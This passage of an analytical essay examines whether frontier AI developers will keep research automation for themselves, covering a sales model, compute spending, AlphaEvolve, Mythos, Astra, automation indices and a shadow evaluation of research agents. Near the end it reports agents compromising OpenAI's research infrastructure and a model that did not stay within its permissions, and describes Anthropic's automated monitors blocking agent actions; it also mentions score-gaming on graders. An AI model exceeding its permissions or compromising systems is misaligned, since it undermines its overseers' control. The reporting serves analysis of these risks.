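| Price alone | 10 | 20 − 0.2r | 50 | 50 |
| Also the lost lead | 6 | 20 − 0.2r | 70 | 30 |
| Also the doubled value of research | 6 | 40 − 0.4r | 85 | 15 |
| Also the future computing power | 11 | 40 − 0.4r | 72.5 | 27.5 |

Making research more valuable in this way never brings sales to zero. Another doubling would only halve them again, because the hundredth unit is still worth nothing in research and the developer always gains more by selling it. Sales stop if losing the lead takes away 15 or more per unit sold, which cancels the gain from both the price and the future computing power. They also stop if research stays productive at a larger scale. If the r-th unit were worth 40 − 0.2r, the hundredth would be worth 20, more than the 11 from a sale,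 so the developer would keep everything.

Whether sales would stop therefore depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Automation could well slow the decline, because automated researchers can direct many more experiments at once than a human team can. Reed raises the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back even fully automated research. This shortage, usually cited as a reason to expect slower progress, would also make chips for running experiments more valuable to the developer and give it more reason to keep them.

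The model also keeps the price at 10 while research doubles in value, which is questionable. If automated research is worth more to the developer, it is probably worth more to its customers too. Suppose customers now pay 20 and each sale reduces the value of the developer's lead by 8, ignoring future computing power. A sale is then worth a net 12, and setting 40 − 0.4r equal to 12 gives r = 70, so the developer sells 30 units, as it did before automation. The objection works only if automation increases the value of the developer's own use by more than it increases what outsiders will pay. This may well be true of a leading developer, whose unpublished methods and data could make the same AI model more productive in its own laboratory than elsewhere.

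The loss of lead averages 4 per unit sold, but it may also differ between customers. For example, one customer in five might be a rival, with each unit sold to a rival reducing the developer's lead by 20 and other sales not reducing it at all. If the developer can identify the rivals and has enough other customers, it can refuse the rivals without reducing its total sales. Hoarding would then take the form of a ban on particular customers or uses, perhaps through a contract clause, while the developer's overall business kept growing.

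### Scarce this year, less scarce later

Computing power is scarce in the short run. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if research suddenly becomes more valuable, it can't get more machines in the same quarter.

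The limit is looser over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The five best-equipped developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A leading developer could therefore still outbid other users for machines.

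If the developer in the last row of the table had 200 units of capacity, it would still use 72.5 for research and would sell the other 127.5. In the model, all extra capacity goes to customers because the returns to research keep falling at the same rate and the price stays the same. In practice, a large increase in capacity would lower the price, and better automated researchers would find more uses for the capacity.

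Frontier developers even rent chips to one another. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists Google and SpaceXAI, which both train frontier models, among the companies contracted to supply Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company.

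Automating AI research requires chips, so these contracts show that developers will sell a rival something important for enough money. They are weaker evidence that developers would sell their best research automation. Google would have protected little by refusing, because Anthropic could have looked for chips elsewhere, but a leader's best research model may have no substitute.

### How developers divide their computing power

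Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its 2024 computing budget on research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users, so research took almost three-quarters. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that reached journalists, and they include projections for the last months of the year.

OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI's estimate assumes two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research in 2024. A longer period would make research's share larger. However, the $1.8 billion for running models for users presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so more computing went to serving the public than OpenAI's budget shows.

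The final training of GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's major models of the period, can have used only a limited part of the $5 billion research budget. Epoch AI's high estimates of 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour give a cost of about $1.2 billion. The rest of the budget paid for other models and for experiments, which are the kind of work automated researchers would need more of. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2025 was higher, at about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

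Anthropic's prospectus gives its total computing bill, and Tom's Hardware estimated how much of it went to training, research and internal use. The table leaves out free access to Claude, which cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 and at most $640 million in the first half of 2026.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing for customers | Training, research and internal use | Source |
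|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion | about $5 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.02 billion | at least $1.20 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

The share of Anthropic's half-yearly bill spent on serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though that spending more than doubled. The bill grew by $6.6 billion, of which about $4.7 billion went to training, research and internal use.

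Over the same period, selling became far more profitable. Anthropic took in about $1.14 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.84 a year later. In the model, raising the price from 10 to 60 would make the developer sell everything, unless research had also become much more valuable. Anthropic still gave most of its new capacity to its own work while customers were waiting, which is good evidence that it values its own use of that capacity very highly, as the objection predicts.

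This isn't proof, because the next customer might pay less than the average one, and a company can't easily reassign a cluster of chips in the middle of a training run. The average return also varies greatly between developers. For August to December 2025, Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* (2026) estimates OpenAI's revenue at $6 billion and its cost of running models at $4 billion, or $1.50 of revenue for every dollar spent running them. On those figures, research could be worth much less at OpenAI than at Anthropic and still be a better use of chips than serving customers.

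The figures also can't show hoarding, because most of the research budget may be an investment in later sales. A developer that trains a model for months and then rents it to the public has kept nothing back in the end. Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. The published accounts therefore don't show how much of that computing power automated researchers use, which matters most for the objection.

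### Sales pay for research

A developer that stops selling must find another way to pay for its chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost twice its total computing bill of $8.95 billion, so its customers paid for the computing used in research as well as the computing used to serve them. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, but still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

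More recent figures are less certain. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which would be a rise of 45% in three months. The prospectus does not include this figure.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a whole year, exceeded $40 billion by late August 2026. A year earlier it had been $13 billion. OpenAI could not have paid for its 2025 research from sales alone, but without sales it would have needed $13 billion more from investors and lenders.

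Long contracts for computing power make revenue more important. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five Anthropic deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. Reuters, relying on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80% of it whether or not it used the machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would put great pressure on Anthropic's margins.

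In the model, such contracts make revenue more valuable. If the money from each sale secures future computing power worth 10 instead of 5, the developer sells 40 units instead of 27.5. A company with bills of this size would find it very hard to stop selling, even if it preferred to use every chip itself.

Investors can weaken the pressure to sell for a time. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, enough to cover more than seven years of computing at the rate of early 2026, but little more than one year of the five largest contracts. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller company that Stix and colleagues discuss, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so its investors are funding research with no sales in the meantime.

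Outside shareholders may also have little power to make a developer sell its research capability. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. If the people in control believed that automated research would soon be worth more than any revenue, they could decide not to sell it.

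A developer that earns enough from other products, such as AI for office work and software, can pay for its chips and research without letting anyone else use its research automation. The need for money is therefore a good reason to expect developers to keep selling AI, but a weaker reason to expect them to sell research automation.

### Pressure from rivals' releases

When a rival releases a similar model, selling can become more attractive to a developer even though the price falls. Customers can get nearly the same help from the rival, so a developer that keeps its model back gives up revenue and protects very little. In the last row of the table, a rival's release might cut the lost lead from 4 to 1 per sale and the price from 10 to 8. A sale would then be worth 8 − 1 + 5 = 12, and the developer would sell 30 units instead of 27.5.

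Customers seem to move quickly between developers. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers shifted work to cheaper Chinese ones. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its competitors'. A developer that held back its best model for a year in this market could lose much of the income that pays for the next one.

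Competition is a good reason to expect sales while several developers are closely matched, but it offers buyers little protection once one of them has pulled ahead. A leader whose private model is far better than anything on sale needs to release only enough to keep its customers, and it has more to lose by releasing the rest. Stix and colleagues expect that companies might then stop releasing their most advanced systems and concentrate on reaching AGI first.

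### Customers' data and the rest of the economy

Reed argues that developers need customers to learn from. In his view, models become good at what they practise, and the records needed for that practice don't exist for most work. The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate or run a company, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing either. He doesn't think automated researchers could simulate the missing experience, because nobody knows how a market will react to a product until real customers have reacted. He concludes that automating AI research won't quickly produce a system that excels at everything, and that the laboratories will have to deploy their models throughout the economy.

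This argument applies less to AI research than to most occupations. Reed treats coding as the great exception, because a program's text is the work itself rather than a description of it. Much of AI research is coding, and a frontier developer's own staff produce detailed records of their experiments every day. The developer therefore needs outside customers less for learning AI research than for learning drone design or cancer research.

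Reed would still see a danger in a closed laboratory, where automated researchers might raise their models' test scores without improving the underlying ability. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench. Customers would expose such failures. But a developer can discover them by selling its models for ordinary work, without also selling those customers its research automation. Reed himself raises the possibility that a developer could avoid selling altogether by running its own businesses. Even when it does sell, customers have to agree to share their data.

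Ordinary work may also be worth more than faster research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, are among those who expect most of AI's value to come from automating work across the economy. To illustrate with invented numbers, a developer that halves the cost of a $10 billion annual research programme through automation saves $5 billion a year. If its AI does office work that now costs employers $10 trillion a year, and the developer keeps 1% of that sum, it earns $100 billion a year.

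The comparison understates the value of automated research, because the main benefit is a better model, not a smaller wage bill. If a better model would win the developer another 1% of the office work, faster research would also be worth $100 billion a year. But the developer would earn that money only by selling customers what its research produces. Someone who values a lead for the power it brings, as in Dai's example, would reason differently.

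A developer with ordinary commercial aims would therefore want to sell the office work and keep the research for itself. This is difficult when one general model does both, because a customer who rents it to write business software can also ask it to write training code. The developer would have to sell an older or weaker version, or control how customers use the model.

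## Use inside laboratories before sale or without it

From 2024 to 2026, the large developers used AI heavily in their own research while also selling it to customers. Whether internal use or sale came first varied by system, as did the reasons for any delay.

### Telling the patterns and reasons apart

A developer may use a system in-house before selling it, give it to staff and customers at about the same time, or use it without ever selling it. A system can also move from one pattern to another. Use without sale is the hardest to establish, because a model that has not been sold may still go on sale later.

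A developer may withhold a system because it is expensive to run, because it wants to keep the system from rivals, or because it worries about safety. Outsiders can look for evidence of the reason in whom the developer refuses and on what terms. If the problem is cost, the developer would probably sell access at a high enough price. If it is hoarding the system, its restrictions would probably apply mainly to rivals and their AI research. If it is worried about safety, it would probably restrict its own staff too, and refuse even customers who offer more money.

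These signs are imperfect because a safety restriction also keeps a model away from rivals, and a company with both motives would probably mention only safety. Some delays involve no withholding, because the developer still has to test the system, write the documentation and find enough chips to serve customers.

### The claim that internal use comes first

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that the world's most advanced AI systems would be used first inside the companies that develop them. They also thought it likely that a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, would stay there, "possibly for the entirety of their service period".

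The prediction that laboratories would have models internally before selling them is almost a truism, since a developer always has a model before its customers do. It is informative only if the developer uses the model in the meantime. The evidence available to Stix and colleagues was thin. They mention, for example, that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, but this doesn't show whether the AI was ahead of anything on sale. They acknowledge a significant gap in what outsiders know about internal deployment. Their definition is also narrow, because it covers only systems available exclusively to their developer. It excludes a model that both staff and customers use, however much research the staff do with it.

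Better evidence came from a closed workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with participants from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that frontier developers already used their own best models to build better ones, and that researchers often began using a new model before its public release. Private conversations convinced Toner and her colleagues that this use was widespread and not just a marketing claim.

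An employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score. This was far more than he could have made by himself. A successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Developers also used language models on a massive scale to judge the output of other models, for instance when filtering training data. Judging output in this way is a service in Drexler's sense, although outsiders never see it.

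Toner and colleagues add that a developer's researchers have advantages even when customers can use the same model. The researchers know its strengths and weaknesses, so they can choose tasks that suit it. AI research is also the work they know best, so they test and adapt the model for it. Buyers would therefore lack some of these advantages even if the developer sold the model on the day its staff started using it.

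The workshop's evidence is mostly accounts from participants, some of whom work for the companies in question. It establishes that companies commonly used models internally before selling them, but it doesn't give a typical length for the delay. It also doesn't show that the companies were holding anything back, since trying a new model on real work is a sensible way to test it before release.

### AlphaEvolve, from Google's data centres to its customers

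Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, has an unusually well-documented history of use before sale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then looks for versions that do better by the person's criteria.

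The search then runs in a loop. The system takes an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes to particular lines. The system makes the changes and runs the new version, first on easy tests and then, if it passes, on harder ones. Promising versions go into the database, where later rounds can start from them. Google used two of its general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

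The automatic score makes this reliable. A language model may suggest nonsense, but a nonsensical change lowers the score or crashes the program, and the system discards it. The need for an automatic score also limits the system to problems that a computer can grade. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks needing manual experiments are out of its scope, and it doesn't choose which problems are worth solving.

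Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking the available machines when a new job arrives, and a simulator scored each candidate rule by replaying past workloads. Google then tested the best-scoring rule on recent workloads that hadn't been used in the search, and introduced it throughout its data centres. Measurements afterwards showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

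AlphaEvolve was also used to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training involves multiplying enormous tables of numbers, which a program splits into smaller blocks. The best block size depends on the shape of the tables and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, and candidates were scored by their running time on real chips. The team used half of the table shapes it had collected in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the program 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces a program's running time by about 19%, which implies that this program had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

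AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though this contribution matters less because the company's other design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

These gains are more convincing than most claims about automated research, since Google measured the data-centre gain after putting the new rule into use. They are also small, and although a 1% saving in training time is valuable to a company that trains models on this scale, it would give that company little lead over other developers. The saving in labour may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising such a program used to take engineers several months and now takes days of automated experiments. The process is recursive in Drexler's sense, because Gemini proposed changes that sped up Gemini's training.

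Google did not make any of this public until 14 May 2025, when it disclosed that the data-centre rule had been in production for over a year (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). At that point, it was planning early access for selected academics and only exploring whether to offer the system more widely. Google opened a private preview for cloud customers on 9 December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

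Google therefore used the system productively for at least eighteen months before its first cloud customers, and for more than two years before general sale. It kept using the system after sales began. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of its AI chips. In one case, the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that previously took people months.

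Buyers can use AlphaEvolve for AI development, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius list training large AI models among the problems it suits. They quote engineers at Klarna, a payments company, who used it to double the speed of one of their largest training pipelines after it explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. The reported speedup comes from a satisfied customer in a sales announcement, and a pipeline that Google's own engineers had already refined would have offered less room for improvement. Still, AlphaEvolve is a clear example of a frontier developer selling a research tool that it also uses.

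Google's AlphaEvolve service provides a choice of language models, the database and the component that writes the prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, while customers write and run their own evaluation function. Google's best results depended on a simulator of its data centres and direct access to its chips, and buyers have to find their own equivalents.

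Google has given no reason for the long delay. It may have been hoarding the technology before May 2025, when nobody outside the company knew what it had. But hoarding poorly explains the later delay, because Google then published a detailed account of the method and the data-centre rule itself. Competitors built on that account. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which first appeared that October, presents a similar open-source system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. By the time Google started selling, a refusal to sell would have protected little.

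The evidence suggests that laboratories used their tools internally before selling them, and then did both at once. Much of the delay may have come from the ordinary work of turning an internal tool into a product, though nothing rules out a competitive motive in the first year.

### Claude Mythos, from staff to selected organisations

Google delayed a tool built around general models. Anthropic's Mythos models are themselves general, so withholding one affects every kind of work.

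Anthropic's research staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026. In a company poll of 130 of them that month, the median respondent estimated that the model multiplied their output by about four, according to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also tested how well its models could choose the next step in a research session. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, made a better choice than the human researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

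Outsiders first got access to the preview in April, when Anthropic offered it to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept it from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In their joint system card, a safety document dated 9 June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to do harm, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

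Anthropic's researchers were working with a Mythos model at least ten weeks before the June releases. In-house use came first, then restricted access, then release, and the stated reason for the restriction is safety. The choice of recipients fits that reason, since a developer concerned only about cost would not have needed to select customers for their defensive work. But the restriction had the same effect on AI research as hoarding would have. An outside laboratory couldn't simply buy Mythos Preview to speed up its experiments, while Anthropic's staff used it for that purpose.

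A model too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to use in-house. Anthropic could reply that it can supervise its own agents, meaning copies of the model that carry out tasks with some independence, much more closely than a customer's. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 an automatic monitor checked every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Closer supervision is a reasonable answer to the risk of a thief or saboteur using the model, but a weaker answer to the risk of a fault in the model itself, which could do damage inside the laboratory too.

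### What Anthropic's automation index measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a more systematic measure of how much of its research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

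For example, an engineer might ask Claude why a training run has slowed down. If she tells it which records to examine, reads what it finds and directs the next step, the work is at AL3. If she describes the problem once and checks the repair at the end, it is at AL4.

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

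IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI use in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including staff messages and other documents. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI use.

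The most obvious weakness is that Claude was judging Claude. A separate copy can catch careless mistakes, but it may share the first copy's idea of what counts as leading. Using levels also makes gradual change look sudden. Suppose engineers used to correct Claude three times during a typical task, then twice, then once, and only the last of these counts as supervision. The improvement would be steady, but the index would show nothing at first and then a jump. The rise from under 1% to 26% may partly reflect many tasks crossing the same threshold within a few months.

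The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose that every task takes the same amount of human time, that the 26% led by Claude now take none, and that the rest take as long as before. The staff would then work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude also halved the time for another 64% of tasks, human time would fall to 42% of what it was, and the staff would work about 2.4 times as fast. Both calculations treat people's time as the only constraint, but experiments also have to wait for chips.

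The March poll, in which the median researcher estimated a fourfold increase in output, is hard to reconcile with these figures. Respondents may have been thinking of the tasks where Claude helped most, or of how much code they wrote. Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought that survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before full automation. The index at least covers stages short of full automation, and it relies on work records instead of impressions.

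Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several other organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could check Claude's ratings by rating a sample of the tasks themselves and comparing the answers.

The 26% figure covers Claude as a whole, so it can't show how much of the work Anthropic did with models that customers could also rent. It is good evidence that Anthropic used Claude extensively inside the company, but almost no evidence about whether it withheld models from customers. The evidence on the number of agents is stronger. In August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, running on chips that could otherwise have served customers.

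### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI published its measurements eleven days before Anthropic did. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

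OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the tasks researchers gave agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and determine whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months.

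The figure counts every intervention equally, whether it was a brief clarification or a rescue from a serious mistake. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If a disproportionate number of these were open-ended research questions, where success is hard to define, the remaining tasks would make the agents look more capable than they are.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves, so the figure doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

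OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown a lot. Agents became so good at fixing problems with the internal research systems that one support team stopped holding its help sessions. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, which matches Drexler's expectation that choosing what to investigate would be among the last tasks automated.

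The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using over $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, or over $150,000 a year at 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. These figures show what OpenAI could have charged for the same use if customers had wanted it, and the company's own cost was presumably lower. OpenAI can put a market price on this work because much of it resembles something the company sells. Its researchers rely heavily on Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI also offers to the public.

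Codex is a fairly clear case of a tool being used in-house and sold at the same time. The models that power it in-house may sometimes be newer than those available to customers. The CSET workshop found that this was common among frontier developers.

OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 applied to its own researchers. On 20 July, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most advanced model, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%.

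These restrictions are what one would expect from a developer with a genuine safety concern, since they slowed OpenAI's own work on its best model when the company was eager to release it. But restricting Astra freed few chips for customers and had little effect on how much computing OpenAI kept for research, because researchers found other uses for the chips within the laboratory. The computing power allocated to other models in the same kind of training rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

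OpenAI began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations on 3 September. Internal work again came before restricted access, and safety is the best-supported reason for the restrictions.

### Models that have not gone on sale

OpenAI had planned to release that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model has completed its long initial training on general data but not the additional training that shapes its final behavior.

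Safety is a convincing reason, because a model that exceeds its permissions endangers the company that runs it as well as customers. Hoarding would be an odd reason for OpenAI to drop a release it had already planned. But OpenAI keeps the base model, which is most of what it paid for. If the additional training succeeds, it could sell a descendant of GPT-6.1 Astra within months, and the case would become one of internal use before sale.

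GPT-6.1 Astra is also an uncertain example of use without sale. The evidence suggests that OpenAI decided not to sell the model for safety reasons. OpenAI tested it, but testing a model is different from using it as a researcher, and the evidence does not establish whether it ever contributed to AI research.

The mathematics model is the opposite case, because there is plenty of evidence that it was used but no established reason why it was held back. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). In September, OpenAI had announced a claim, based on the same model's work, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical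 step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI had therefore been using the model productively for at least several weeks while nobody outside could rent it. By giving away the results, a company can benefit from a model's reputation without selling the model. OpenAI's model may be very expensive to run, it may be awaiting safety tests in a year when OpenAI had become much more cautious about releases, or the company may want to keep it from competitors. A few weeks is short compared with Google's delay of at least eighteen months for AlphaEvolve.

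A model that excels at mathematical proofs might be only moderately useful for designing AI training methods, because researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. The 722 manuscripts contain no evidence that OpenAI uses the model for AI research.

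## What outside buyers can get

In late 2026, outsiders who want help with AI research can rent coding agents much like those that frontier developers' researchers use, buy packaged research agents, or pay another company to run their training jobs. A fourth group of sellers mostly supplies the frontier developers. Outsiders can't rent the model that wrote OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts.

### Coding agents for hire

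A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a general model with tools that let it read files, change code, run programs and respond to the results. Coding agents are made for programmers in general, but much of AI research consists of writing training code, repairing failed runs and analysing results, so they are also research services, though few buyers think of them that way.

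The services available to outside buyers resemble the earlier hypothetical of one rented general model more than Drexler's picture of many distinct systems. They also leave the buyer dependent on the seller, and sometimes on the seller's government. In the summer of 2026, after a US export-control directive interrupted access to its newest models, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations only after the government approved. Subscribers who regained access to Fable 5 could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, then had to buy usage credits to keep using it. An outside laboratory that had built its experiments around either model would have had to stop them or switch models.

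### A test on two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents of this kind can do on their own. They saw problems with both of the usual tests. One gives an agent a score to improve, which leaves out deciding what to try and what would count as an answer. The other sends AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, whose decisions are erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

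Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation". An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then review the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether engineers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records, and how to detect a drop in their accuracy on new data before anyone knows the correct answers.

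For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, an agent program that runs models from different developers. It had a computer with full internet access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It could start helper agents and request reviews from another copy of the model and from outside reviewing tools. The agents originally had five days, but they rated the drafts they submitted below the standard for acceptance, so the team gave them a sixth.

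The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers, though the team had to fix a fault in OpenClaw and later asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the test, nine of eleven expert collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, so the engineering went better than most had expected.

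But the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1. The reviewer of the personality paper found the choice of traits unprincipled and the experiments bizarre. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's substitute alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones; guessing would score 0.5.

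Both agents started well, with ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and didn't look for another, though it had more than a hundred hours left.

The automated reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to collect new data or start over. They also lost track of their instructions and budgets. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them, and both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

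Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to find out whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the earlier problems. The new agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It used a real dataset, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

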